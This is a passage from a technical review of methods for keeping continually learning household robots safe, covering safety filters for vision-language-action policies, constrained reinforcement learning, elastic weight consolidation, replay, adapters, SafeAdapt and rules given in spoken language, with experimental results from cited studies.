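In simulated tabletop tasks with added obstacles, the VLA π0.5 avoided collisions in 23.1% of episodes without the filter and 91.2% with it. Task success rose from 49.1% to 55.5%, partly because a collision can ruin a task, but it fell from 49.5% to 39.0% in one group of tasks. A rival filter that protected only the end of the arm avoided collisions less often (73.0%) but finished more tasks. The two filters finished about as many tasks without a collision. On a real Franka arm, Wilkinson and colleagues showed the filtered policy moving a banana to a bowl through clutter, then again while a person and a ball kept getting in the way. These were demonstrations, so there is no failure rate for them.

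*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tests a filter that protects a robot arm's gripper, wrist and forearm and tracks the hazard with a camera. In a hardware test of only 16 episodes per condition, a small robot arm touched the object it was meant to avoid in 3 episodes with the filter and 11 without. It completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without. In simulation, when the hazard moved 5 centimetres but the filter's estimate of its position stayed fixed, the filter lost about 72% of its protection.

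Some failures are harder to define than collisions. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any, a requirement that is hard to write as a formula. They recorded 1,300 attempts, most of them random movements and 150 of them deliberate spills, and labelled the images that showed spilled sweets. They used the recordings to train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and ran the reachability calculation on its predictions.

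They then tested the filter on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. The researchers had secretly sealed the opening during the training demonstrations, so nothing ever fell out. With an open bag, the policy spilled in 73.4% of 15 attempts. The filter reduced this to 26.4%, and in three of the four remaining spills only one Skittle fell out. The same filter, unchanged, did not stop a well-trained policy from doing its task, and it corrected a human operator who pulled too sharply. Of these experiments, this is the closest to the case that matters for lifelong learning, in which the controller changes and the filter stays the same.

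Chuang and colleagues trained a filter to correct a 16-joint robot hand so that it dropped objects such as a knife and a wineglass less often while turning them in its fingers. They tested it over 4,800 target positions in 13.3 hours. When the hand received the object's exact position from motion capture, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4, each over 1,200 targets, but the share of targets reached also fell, from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a wrist camera, drops fell from 88 to 46. Wineglass drops fell only from 51 to 40.

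*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) transfers an image-based filter from simulation to a Unitree G1 humanoid. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) replaces the abrupt switch to a safety action with a smoother, barrier-style correction. In a simulated driving task where the unfiltered policy was safe 41% of the time, this method matched a switching filter's safety rate with corrections that were 45% smaller.

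In the tests by Wilkinson, Agarwal, Chuang and Nakamura, none of the filtered policies was learning while the filter protected it. The hand filter was trained on top of one frozen policy, with random noise added to that policy's commands for variety. A policy that has since learned a new grip could propose movements unlike any in the filter's training. Retraining the filter takes about four hours, but the new filter would then need testing, and the maker would again have to wait for a release.

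### Hazards outside the model

A distance filter wouldn't stop the robot from leaving the pan handle sticking out over the hob, because the robot isn't near anyone when it puts the pan there. The same is true of leaving medicine on a low shelf or a stair gate open. If no engineer defined the hazard, the learning policy can lose any behaviour that protected against it, and the filter won't block the resulting actions.

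However, the list of constraints can grow. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) notes that earlier barrier filters for VLAs already covered semantic constraints, which depend on what an object is, as well as geometric ones. Nakamura and colleagues added spilling as a constraint by using labelled images instead of a formula, and *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user set a learned filter's constraint from an image while the robot is running. But the Skittles filter has to recalculate *V* for each new constraint, and its world model needs examples of failures, which are easy to collect when the failure is spilled sweets and much harder when it is harm to a toddler.

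A robot still has to recognise a hazard that is on the list. In six of 624 simulated episodes, Agarwal's system gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, so the filter worked correctly but guarded a different object.

### When the filter's model of the robot ages

Worn brakes can make a barrier function fail, as they did with the fixed margin in the earlier example. If an engineer lets the approach speed reach five times *h* per second, a robot walking at 1.2 metres per second gets no correction until *h* falls to 24 centimetres. That is just enough with new brakes, but 12 centimetres too little with worn ones. Wilkinson and colleagues state that their guarantee carries over to the physical arm only if the motors follow the commanded speed closely enough.

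Learned filters become outdated in the same way, and with less warning. The Skittles filter worked with a green bag and a purple bag, but failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which were stiffer and had different contents. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can hallucinate in situations its training data didn't cover, so the filter may wrongly predict that they are safe.

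Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University address this by continually updating the filter's model with recent data and giving older data less weight. If the weight falls by 1% a day, data from ten weeks ago has about half the weight of today's. The model would track gradual brake wear well. But data from a wet floor last seen six months ago would have only about a sixth of the weight of today's, so the filter could forget something important too. Updating the filter also weakens the original reason for trusting it, which was that it stayed fixed. Feeding measured braking into a tested formula, as described earlier, is a more modest compromise. Zhou and colleagues point out that guarantees still don't cover an abrupt change beyond the limits the designer assumed.

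### When no safe action exists

Every filter described above assumes that the robot starts in a state from which some safe action is available, but a person's movements can leave it with none. For example, if an elderly man's knees give way while a robot is helping him out of a chair, holding on may wrench his arm and letting go will drop him. Standing still doesn't avoid the problem, because the robot must still either hold on or let go.

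What a robot should do when its filter finds no command that satisfies every condition is a design decision that deserves more attention than it gets. Agarwal's filter runs the policy's original command and logs the failure. This is reasonable for a research prototype but alarming in a nursery, because the robot then acts unfiltered in the situations that are hardest for the filter.

*FAITH* (2026) instead trains its filter to predict the harm from each action. When no action is acceptable, the filter favours those with lower predicted harm. With the falling man, that might mean lowering him slowly. This is clearly better than giving up, but someone has to decide how bad a bruised arm is compared with a fall, and the filter relies on a prediction instead of a guarantee. Reachability helps earlier, by keeping the robot out of situations it could not safely leave, when its model can predict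 them.

### How a filter can hide an unsafe policy

The objection most relevant to lifelong learning is that a good filter can hide a policy's deterioration. Anisimov and colleagues warn that shields may "mask catastrophic forgetting of safe behaviour rather than prevent it". For example, after months of learning, a home robot's policy might no longer slow down near children, but the family would see no difference because the filter slows the robot every time.

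Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous commands, and the policy proposes one every 1,000 hours. After further learning, the policy proposes 100 every 1,000 hours. Over the next 100 hours of operation, the filter will receive about ten dangerous commands and have a 90% chance of stopping them all. Anyone who counts accidents will probably conclude that nothing has changed, even though the policy now proposes dangerous commands a hundred times as often. The calculation also assumes that the filter is as reliable as before, which is optimistic if the policy now takes the robot into untested situations.

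Training behind a filter can make this worse. FAITH trains the policy only for success at the task, with the filter's corrections already applied. A dangerous proposal that the filter turns into a harmless movement can leave the policy's score unchanged, so training does not directly discourage it. A maker might accept this and treat the policy and filter as a single unit, but then the filter is no longer a backup for a policy that avoids danger itself.

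Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that logs must separate the actions a policy proposed from those the robot executed. In the example above, the proposed actions would show about ten dangerous commands in 100 hours, where there used to be one in 1,000 hours, and the maker could act before anyone was hurt. The separation also matters for training, because if the log records only that the robot crossed the kitchen without incident, the next round of learning will treat the policy's original command as a success.

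The number of corrections depends on the robot's surroundings as well as its policy. Agarwal's filter altered about a quarter of all control steps with a policy that never changed, and the rate depended more on the layout of the scene than on how the policy was configured. A large new sofa in a home could double the number of corrections. A fairer comparison runs the old and new policies on the same recorded scenes and counts the dangerous commands each proposes, without executing them. A monitor could also track corrections as the robot works, if it can distinguish a worse policy from a more crowded room.

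## Training the robot to keep safe behaviour as it learns

A robot that has learned to turn pan handles inward will do so even if its safety filter can't recognise a pan handle. The third approach aims to keep habits like this in the policy while the robot learns new chores. A maker can use the same methods whether it retrains the policy centrally for the next release or lets the robot learn at home, and it can still run a safety filter on the policy's actions.

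### Why the policy itself should be safe

When conditions fall outside the range a safety filter was designed for, such as when the brakes are worn, the filter still corrects the robot's actions, but *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) notes that it no longer guarantees safety. People nearby still have some protection if the policy itself has learned to slow down around them.

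Corrections can also put a robot in situations its policy wasn't trained on. A VLA usually learns from demonstrations in which no filter interfered. If a filter then pushes the arm ten centimetres sideways to avoid a child's hand, the cameras may show a scene unlike any in the demonstrations, and the policy's next proposal may be poor. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by collecting more varied demonstrations. A policy that seldom proposes dangerous movements would also have this problem less often, because it would need fewer corrections.

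Training can teach a policy to need fewer corrections. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies for a competitive touchdown game train with the filter that will guard them later, and learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. This works because an override interrupts the policy's plan and makes winning harder. It probably wouldn't work for corrections that don't affect the task, which is the weakness of FAITH's training.

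*VLSA* (2025) argues against relying on training, which usually treats safety as a soft objective. When the robot is running, its behaviour then depends on a network's probabilistic outputs, and nothing enforces a boundary. This is a good reason to keep a filter as well, at least for hazards that someone has defined.

### Reward, cost and a limit

Most safe training builds on reinforcement learning. A policy tries actions, a program scores the results with a number called the reward, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. The standard way to include safety is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which scores dangerous behaviour separately from the reward and sets a limit on it. If an engineer instead subtracted points from the reward for dangerous behaviour, a large enough reward for speed would outweigh the penalty.

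A CMDP has six parts:

- the states *s* that the robot and its surroundings can be in
- the actions *a* that the robot can take
- the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that an action leads to each next state
- the reward *r*(*s*, *a*)
- the cost *c*(*s*, *a*)
- the limit *d*

("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.) Let *R* be the total reward in one episode, meaning one attempt at the task, and let *C* be the total cost. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

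maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*,

where E is the average over all the episodes that π could produce. For a robot that clears the table, *R* might be the number of plates in the dishwasher and *C* the number of times the robot came within half a metre of a child. With *d* = 0.1, the robot should clear as many plates as it can while coming too close no more than once in ten meals on average.

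A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still far exceed that limit in individual episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with a limit of 25 that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, so it satisfies the constraint, yet in one episode out of ten it incurs four times the limit. An expected-cost limit lets safe episodes offset harmful ones, which a parent would not accept from a robot around their child.

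The problem is common in practice. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks and found that the worst 10% of episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. One algorithm had a mean cost of 19 on one task, below the limit of 25, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. Stricter constraints didn't fix this on the task with dense hazards, where the policies stopped earning reward before their worst episodes came within the limit. In simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods did control the worst episodes without losing much reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. A home may be closer to the navigation tasks, because people tend to stand in the kitchens and doorways where the robot has to work.

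Many algorithms enforce the limit by putting a price on cost. They maximise

E[*R*] − λ(E[*C*] − *d*)

and raise the price λ while the average cost is above *d*. Since the price responds only to the average, it is the same for a policy with many small violations and a policy with a few terrible ones.

Two papers set stricter limits. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the expected cost at each step, so a low cost at one step can't offset a high cost at another. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses the costs so that a limit on the average also limits the probability of any violation. If an episode has *n* steps and the probability of a violation should be at most δ (for example, 0.01, or one episode in 100), each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/*n* and each safe step has a cost of −δ/*n*. With *N* unsafe steps, the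 total is *N* − δ, so keeping the expected total at or below zero means that E[*N*] ≤ δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of them, so it is also at most δ. This guarantee holds only if the policy meets the limit, which training a neural network doesn't ensure.

Researchers have also applied CMDPs to VLAs. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the training method SafeVLA provokes unsafe behaviour, turns it into costs and trains the VLA to complete tasks within limits on those costs. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that this kind of training leaves some violations in place or makes robots too cautious. Its method uses the reachability idea from safety filters. It trains the robot to pursue reward where a learned estimate indicates that the robot can still stay safe, and to recover when it is near unsafe states. A separate model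 that interprets images and text scores how safe each scene looks, so people don't have to label the costs by hand. Across five sets of navigation and manipulation tests, the method cut total cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 0.13.

### When old limits must still hold

A robot that has learned to cook within one limit and then learns to load the dishwasher has to respect both. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, extend the CMDP to a sequence of tasks. Simplified slightly, their definition asks for a policy that earns the most reward on the current task τ, subject to two conditions:

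- E[*R*κ] ≥ *R*\*κ − ε for every earlier task κ
- E[*C*κ] ≤ *d*κ for every earlier task κ and for τ itself

Here *R*\*κ is the reward the policy earned just after learning task κ, and ε is the amount of forgetting the designer will tolerate. This tolerance applies to reward but not to cost, so the robot may cook slightly more slowly after it learns about dishwashers, but its cooking must stay within the original safety limit.

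These limits are still averages. Coursey and colleagues chose them to study trade-offs, and note that if a robot must never break a limit, it must also never forget safety-critical behaviour. Their benchmark tests this kind of learning in simulation, and existing methods generally failed to retain both skill and safety.

The condition on earlier tasks is also hard to check. While the robot practises with the dishwasher, it produces no new evidence about its cooking. Someone has to test the cooking again, simulate it, or rely on a method that limits how far the policy can change.

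Safety limits can also become outdated. Zhou and colleagues advise checking old safety labels against the robot's current dynamics and sensors. For example, a recording that labels a 30-centimetre stopping margin as safe is misleading once the brakes have worn. Tomashevskiy's method in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) adjusts the constraints to forecast conditions and tightens them when the policy may not adapt fast enough. It led to fewer violations than fixed constraints in a simulated highway merge, though the result depends on accurate estimates of the conditions.

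The first lifelong learner of this kind with safety constraints dates from 2015. Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015), in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, gave each task *t* its own short list of policy parameters, α_t, which had to satisfy

*A*_t α_t ≤ *b*_t.

The matrix *A*_t and the vector *b*_t define a safe region of parameter values, for instance those that keep the torque on a joint below a maximum. The parameters for task *t* are α_t = *L* *s*_t, where the columns of *L* are pieces of skill that all tasks share and *s*_t is how much of each piece task *t* needs. After each round of experience, the algorithm finds the best parameters without regard to safety, then moves them to a nearby point inside the safe region.

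In slides of the same title, Eaton, Tutunov and Bou Ammar report tests on a mass on a spring, a pole balanced on a cart and a simulated quadrotor drone. On the drone, their method reached safe parameters after observing a task once, while two methods without constraints needed 510 and 545 observations. The comparison is a little unfair, since only their method was given the safe region. An engineer has to define that region, which is possible for a controller with a few meaningful parameters but not for the millions or billions of weights in a VLA.

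### Elastic weight consolidation

Without a known safe region, training can at least try to leave the important weights alone. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, does this with a penalty. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, train the network on new task B by minimising

*L*(θ) = *L*_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) · *F*_i · (θ_i − θ\*_i)².

*L*_B is the error on the new task. θ_i is the current value of weight *i*, and θ\*_i is its value at the end of training on the old task, so the squared term grows as the weight moves away from its old value. *F*_i measures how much that weight mattered to the old task. λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one (it is unrelated to the λ applied to cost), and Σ adds up the penalty over all the weights.

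Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. Suppose λ is 1, and training on the dishwasher would move two weights by 0.2 each. If the first has *F* = 50, because it matters to how the robot places pans, moving it adds ½ × 50 × 0.04 = 1 to the error. If the second has *F* = 0.5, moving it adds only 0.01. The robot will therefore tend to learn about dishwashers by changing the second weight.

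To estimate *F*_i, engineers run the old policy on the old task, measure how much a tiny change in weight *i* would change the log-probability of each action the policy took, and average the squares of these numbers. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, with everything learned about the weights from the old data used as the starting belief for the new task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate that belief with a bell curve for each weight, centred on θ\*_i and narrow where *F*_i is large. The approximation is good near the old weights but may be poor further away.

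Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) has to protect some of a network's weights more strongly than others. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues protected all the weights equally, their network kept more of its first task but couldn't learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned a series of image-recognition tasks with only a modest rise in errors. Another network trained with EWC learned to play several Atari games in turn, whereas ordinary training never left it able to play more than one.

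For safety, the old situations used to measure *F* matter as much as the formula. If no pans appear in those situations, the weights that turn handles inward may look unimportant, and EWC will leave them free to change. *F* also measures how much each weight influences the robot's actions, whether or not those actions were safe, so EWC protects unsafe behaviour too. Coursey and colleagues tried giving less protection to high-cost behaviour by dividing each sample's contribution to *F* by its cost plus one, but this didn't reliably keep later costs down.

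EWC also sets no absolute limit on how much a weight can change. Anisimov and colleagues point out that a strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty. In the example above, training will still move the pan-placing weight by 0.2 if that reduces the dishwasher error by more than 1.

### Experience replay

Experience replay mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. If the robot trains on old cooking examples while it learns about dishwashers, changes that make its cooking worse raise the training error, so training corrects them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that forgetting doesn't occur when training interleaves data from all the tasks, but that the amount of stored data grows with the number of tasks.

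Engineers have to discard examples because storage is limited. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) stores a fixed amount, equal to 20% of one task's data, shared equally among the earlier tasks. If each task has 100 recorded episodes, the robot keeps 20 after the first task. After ten tasks, it keeps two from each, chosen at random.

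Random selection works badly for rare hazards. Suppose a toddler appears in five of the 100 cooking episodes. When only two episodes remain, there is a 90% chance (95/100 × 94/99) that neither includes the toddler. Those two episodes may still preserve the robot's cooking, since every episode shows how to cook. To preserve its caution around toddlers, engineers would have to mark the episodes with toddlers and never discard them. For a robot that learns in real homes, this could mean storing video of a customer's child for years.

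Replaying stored examples, however well chosen or often repeated, can't directly teach a robot the right response to a scene they don't include. *Beyond Expert Replay* (2026) describes a failure called instruction takeover, in which an old instruction triggers a newer behaviour. After learning to put a bowl on a cabinet, for example, a policy may do so even when told to put the bowl on the stove. Forgetting does seem to depend on the starting model, and *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) gives its main finding in its title.

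*RIFAR* (2026) describes another option, generative replay, which reconstructs old training examples and so reduces the need to store recordings. This would ease the privacy problem, but the reconstructions would also have to include the toddler.

### Separate adapters for new tasks

Engineers can also leave the old weights untouched and store each new skill in a small add-on called an adapter. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) keeps a robot's pretrained policy frozen and adds low-rank adapters for each new task. With a low-rank adapter, a layer that multiplied its input by a matrix *W* multiplies it by *W* + *BA* instead, where *B* and *A* are much thinner matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, *W* has about 16.8 million weights, but an adapter of rank 16 has only 131,072, or 0.8% as many. A component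 called a router selects which adapters to use at each moment.

*Latent-LoRA* (2026) identifies only two ways behaviour on an old task can change if engineers freeze each adapter after training. The router can give weight to the wrong adapter, or several adapters can interfere when the router blends them. Both could happen in a kitchen. A robot cooking beside an open dishwasher might run partly on its dishwasher adapter, which was never trained to handle a hot pan.

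*Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) combines adapters with replay. One adapter learns quickly from the current task, while a second learns only from replayed examples and from signals that preserve earlier behaviour. A gate blends the two to suit the task.

Adapters suit task skills better than safety habits that apply to every task. Cooking can have its own adapter, but the robot should wait at doorways whatever it is doing. Freezing the cooking adapter preserves this habit while the robot cooks, but doesn't guarantee that the robot will keep it when using a new laundry adapter, particularly if nobody came through a doorway in the laundry demonstrations.

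### Safe adaptation on a real robot arm

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), Josifovski, Gu and colleagues combined a cost limit with EWC in a method they call SCDA and tested it on a KUKA industrial arm.

The policy first trains in simulation, where the stiffness and damping of the joints vary widely and the sensor readings contain random errors. Training aims only to reduce cost when the average cost is clearly above its limit, and only to increase reward when it is clearly below. In a band around the limit, training pursues both goals. If the weight changes for the two goals conflict, the algorithm removes from each change the part that works against the other. After training in simulation, the researchers measure how much each weight mattered across the simulated conditions. The policy then continues learning on the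 real arm with an EWC penalty, while the networks that estimate future reward and cost adapt freely.

In the first experiment, the arm used two joints to reach four targets, and an episode ended with a cost if a joint turned too far. The policy learned to reach all four targets in simulation, then practised them one at a time on the real arm. Each target took 100 episodes of up to ten seconds, or about 17 minutes of movement. The cost limit on the real arm was a tenth of the one in simulation.

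The researchers compared versions of the method with and without each part. When they trained the arm only for reward, it sped up, overshot the targets, hit its joint limits and didn't recover, even with EWC. Protecting the old weights was therefore not enough to keep the arm safe. With the cost limit but not EWC, the arm became safer on the current target but did noticeably worse on the others. Only the full combination improved on the original policy when the researchers counted reward and cost across all four targets. This version adapted more slowly, and part of its improvement came from the arm moving more slowly near a target or staying away from one close to a joint limit.

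In the second, harder experiment, the arm had to position a three-fingered gripper around a 5-centimetre box on a stand without hitting anything. After 100 practice episodes on the real arm, the success rate rose from 20% to 60%, and the average cost went from −0.1 to 0 (negative values mean violations). In a realistic simulation, the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. These are averages over only five repeats, and since every success rate is a multiple of 20%, each repeat may have tested only one grasp.

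This is encouraging evidence because the learning took place on a physical robot. But the arm was adapting a task it already knew, over hours at most, while a household robot would learn new chores over years. Josifovski and colleagues assume that any change in the real robot falls within the range of conditions in the simulation, and their system can't detect changes outside that range. The arm also learned about its limits partly by reaching them. That is acceptable when a joint's limit is set ten degrees short of its mechanical end, but a robot can't safely learn how close to pass a toddler by getting too close.

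### SafeAdapt: keeping the weights inside a certified box

SafeAdapt, which Anisimov and colleagues published in April 2026, sets hard limits on a network's weights, whereas EWC penalises changes to them. It calculates a range for each weight such that any network within those ranges behaves safely on the old task, and it keeps the weights within those ranges during training. Bou Ammar and colleagues used a similar safe region, but SafeAdapt computes the region automatically.

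Anisimov and colleagues demonstrate the method on Frozen Lake, a simple game in which a player moves up, down, left or right across a grid of ice squares to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The policy learns one lake and then has to learn another with holes in different places, without forgetting how to avoid the holes in the first.

**Listing the unsafe actions.** For every square on the old lake, the program marks each move that could lead into a hole. It keeps the squares with at least one unsafe move and records the safe moves for each. A rule such as "if a hole is next to you, don't move towards it" can generate the list, so nobody has to write it by hand.

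The program looks for a box of allowed weights centred on the old weights θ\*, in which each weight *i* may move by up to α_i in either direction. It makes the box as large as it can while proving that every network inside it chooses a safe move on every listed square. It can't test infinitely many networks one by one, so it passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If an input of 1 is multiplied by a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and the result is multiplied by a weight between 1 and 2, the output must lie between 0.4 and 1.2.

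The policy then trains on the new lake by ordinary reinforcement learning. After each step, the program clips any weight that has left the box, moving it back to the nearest edge. If a weight started at 0.50 with an allowance of 0.03, and training moves it to 0.56, the program resets it to 0.53. Because the proof covers the whole box, the policy stays safe on the old lake throughout training.

The proof needs a test that works smoothly with probabilities. The policy gives each move a probability and, when running, always takes the most probable one. SafeAdapt adds up the probabilities of the safe moves and requires the total to exceed *M*/(1 + *M*), where *M* is the largest number of safe moves on any listed square.

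Suppose two moves are safe, so the threshold is 2/3. If the safe moves together have a probability above 2/3, at least one of them must be above 1/3, and the unsafe moves together must have less than 1/3. The most probable move must therefore be safe. The same argument works for any number of safe moves *M*, with 1/(1 + *M*) in place of 1/3.

A simple majority would not be enough. If the two safe moves have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and an unsafe move has 0.39, the safe total is 0.61, but the policy takes the unsafe move. The threshold is also stricter than necessary. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 for the safe moves and 0.40 for the unsafe one, the policy acts safely but fails the test. As the number of safe options grows, the threshold approaches 1 and the test becomes very hard to pass.

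Anisimov and colleagues trained each method ten times on a lake laid out as a four-by-four grid. A score of 1.00 is perfect in every column.

| Method | Safe choices on risky squares, old lake | Fully safe runs, old lake | Reward, old lake | Success, new lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

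All three methods mastered the new lake, so success there did not show what the policies had forgotten. After plain retraining, the policy still chose correctly on 88% of the risky squares, but only 10% of its runs on the old lake were safe. This is because a single wrong choice is enough to end a run if the policy's route passes through that square.

The opposite happened in a second game, about collecting good apples and avoiding poisoned ones. After plain retraining or EWC, the policies chose a safe action in only 93% of the risky states, yet every test run was safe because none reached a state where the policy would have made a mistake.

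On lakes of up to 8 by 8 squares, SafeAdapt kept perfect safety on the old lake, with a modest drop in performance on the largest new one. The proof doesn't guarantee that the box contains a good policy for the new task. The ranges also become looser as they pass through more layers, so the box for a large network may be too small for it to learn much.

These grids are much simpler than a kitchen. SafeAdapt needs a finite list of situations, and there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of even ten pixels by ten. It also assumes that the robot always takes its most probable action, but many VLAs generate movements from random noise. The labels in these experiments cover only the next step, so they wouldn't mark the moment when a walking robot is already too close to a wall to stop. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield to cover longer sequences of events.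 If the brakes wear, an action that was safe when the program made the list may become unsafe, even though every weight is still inside the box.

The guarantee also covers only the old task. On the second lake, the policy learned to avoid the new holes through ordinary reward, with no proof that it would succeed. A household version of SafeAdapt could keep a robot turning pan handles inward while it learned to load the dishwasher, but it wouldn't stop the robot from learning to load knives with their points facing up.

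## Teaching the robot the safety rules of each home

The fourth approach adds local rules to the robot's safety specification after delivery. A robot can keep every safe habit it had at delivery and still carry tea over a baby, because its maker didn't know that the baby spends the morning on a play mat in the living room. The parents know this and can state the missing rule in one sentence: "never carry hot drinks over the play mat".

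A robot's mapping software treats a play mat as open floor, so the shortest route from the kettle to the sofa may cross it. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* that many constraints are personal and only become known once a robot is working in a specific home. Their examples include expensive rugs and a corner where someone is exercising. A maker could ship a general rule about keeping hot liquids away from babies, but it only helps when the robot can see the baby. The parents' rule against carrying hot drinks over the play mat also covers a baby under a blanket.

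Adding a rule to the VLA's instructions may not be enough to make the robot follow it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) found that written safety constraints can have little effect on a VLA's actions, and notes that a policy may ignore safety prompts unlike those in its training. Several research groups therefore pass the rule to the safety filter instead.

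### From a sentence to a forbidden region

The play-mat rule has a condition (the robot is holding a hot drink) and a region (the space above the mat). Software first has to extract both from the sentence. In *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), a language model fills in a short form with the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance and any speed limits. The form has no field for what the robot is carrying, because the paper's robot only drives around.

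*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does take the held object into account. For a cup of water near a laptop, its language model produces the pair (laptop, above), a warning to approach the laptop slowly and an instruction to keep the cup level. It produces no such restrictions for a dry sponge, so the arm may carry the sponge straight over the laptop. For hot tea, the equivalent pair would be (play mat, above). The system derives its rules from general knowledge, so a designer would have to add the parents' sentence to the language model's input.

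The robot then has to find the mat. Santos and colleagues give the words and the camera image to an object detector, which draws a box around the matching object. They then use the depth camera to project the box onto the floor. For an arm, which moves in three dimensions, Brunke and colleagues collect points on the object's surface, copy them to a height beyond the arm's reach, and fit a smooth shape around both sets. Over a play mat, this would make a column that the arm must not enter. A function *g* defines the shape. It equals 1 on the column's surface and is larger outside it, so *h* = *g* − 1 can serve as a barrier function.

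A reachability filter also has to recalculate the states from which the robot can no longer avoid the mat. The forbidden region grows from *F* to *F* ∪ *M*, where *M* is the mat. Recalculating the value function *V* from scratch would be slow, so Santos and colleagues start from the old *V*, a technique called warm starting. This saves time because a mat in the living room hardly affects the values in the kitchen. In one of their tests, the update took 3 seconds.

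A robot moving at 1 metre per second can cover 3 metres in those 3 seconds. When Santos and colleagues gave the instruction 12 seconds into a simulated run, the robot couldn't avoid the region completely. The guarantee in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) depends on the assumption that an update never makes the robot's current position unsafe. That assumption fails if a parent shouts the rule when the robot is already above the mat.

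The filter of Santos and colleagues responds by leaving the region as fast as possible, which could spill a full mug. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller allowed for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and tilted the water by only 5.3 degrees.

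After the update, the filter works as it does for any other constraint. As the robot carries the tea, the filter changes its course only when the next movement would take the mug too close to the column. Once the robot puts the mug down, the condition no longer holds and the robot may cross the mat.

### Trials of spoken rules

Santos and colleagues compared four versions of a simulated robot in a home gym and in a hallway with a rug. Only the version whose filter received the spoken rule obeyed it and avoided collisions in both places. Giving the rule only to the route planner didn't work, and that robot hit something in the gym. On a real wheeled robot, the filter kept the robot out of an area marked with caution tape. It reached the goal in 26 seconds, compared with 18 for a robot that drove through the tape. These trials cover too few scenes to give a useful failure rate.

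Feng and colleagues ran five simulated trials for each instruction. With rules such as "avoid the rugs", their robot obeyed in all 20 trials. A version of Santos and colleagues' earlier method that used Feng's filter obeyed in 70% and ran out of time in 45% because it marked too much of the floor as forbidden. With vaguer instructions, such as to be extra careful near stairs, Feng's robot never committed a violation but reached its goal in only 60% of trials. The language model filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. The simulation used perfect sensors, though a real robot in a cluttered office also obeyed an instruction not to go under a standing desk.

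Brunke and colleagues ran the closest experiment to the play-mat rule. People steered a real Franka arm through three scenes, with 40 runs for each type of filter. When the arm carried a cup of water near books, it violated a constraint 70% of the time without a filter and 65% of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the rule-based filter, it violated none in 40 runs. This is strong evidence that the filter can enforce a rule, but the count includes only violations of rules the system had generated. If the language model overlooked a hazard, the arm could run into it without adding to the count.

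In a separate test with more than 50 constraints, the better of two prompting methods found 99% of the correct rules, but only 60% of the rules it produced were correct. A robot with that accuracy would rarely miss a hazard but would often avoid harmless things. Enforcing the rules again looks like the easier part in trials of CORE, a system Ravichandran and colleagues built to infer rules from camera images. According to Tsai and colleagues, CORE's remaining failures in 30 trials on a four-legged robot came from misunderstanding the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place.

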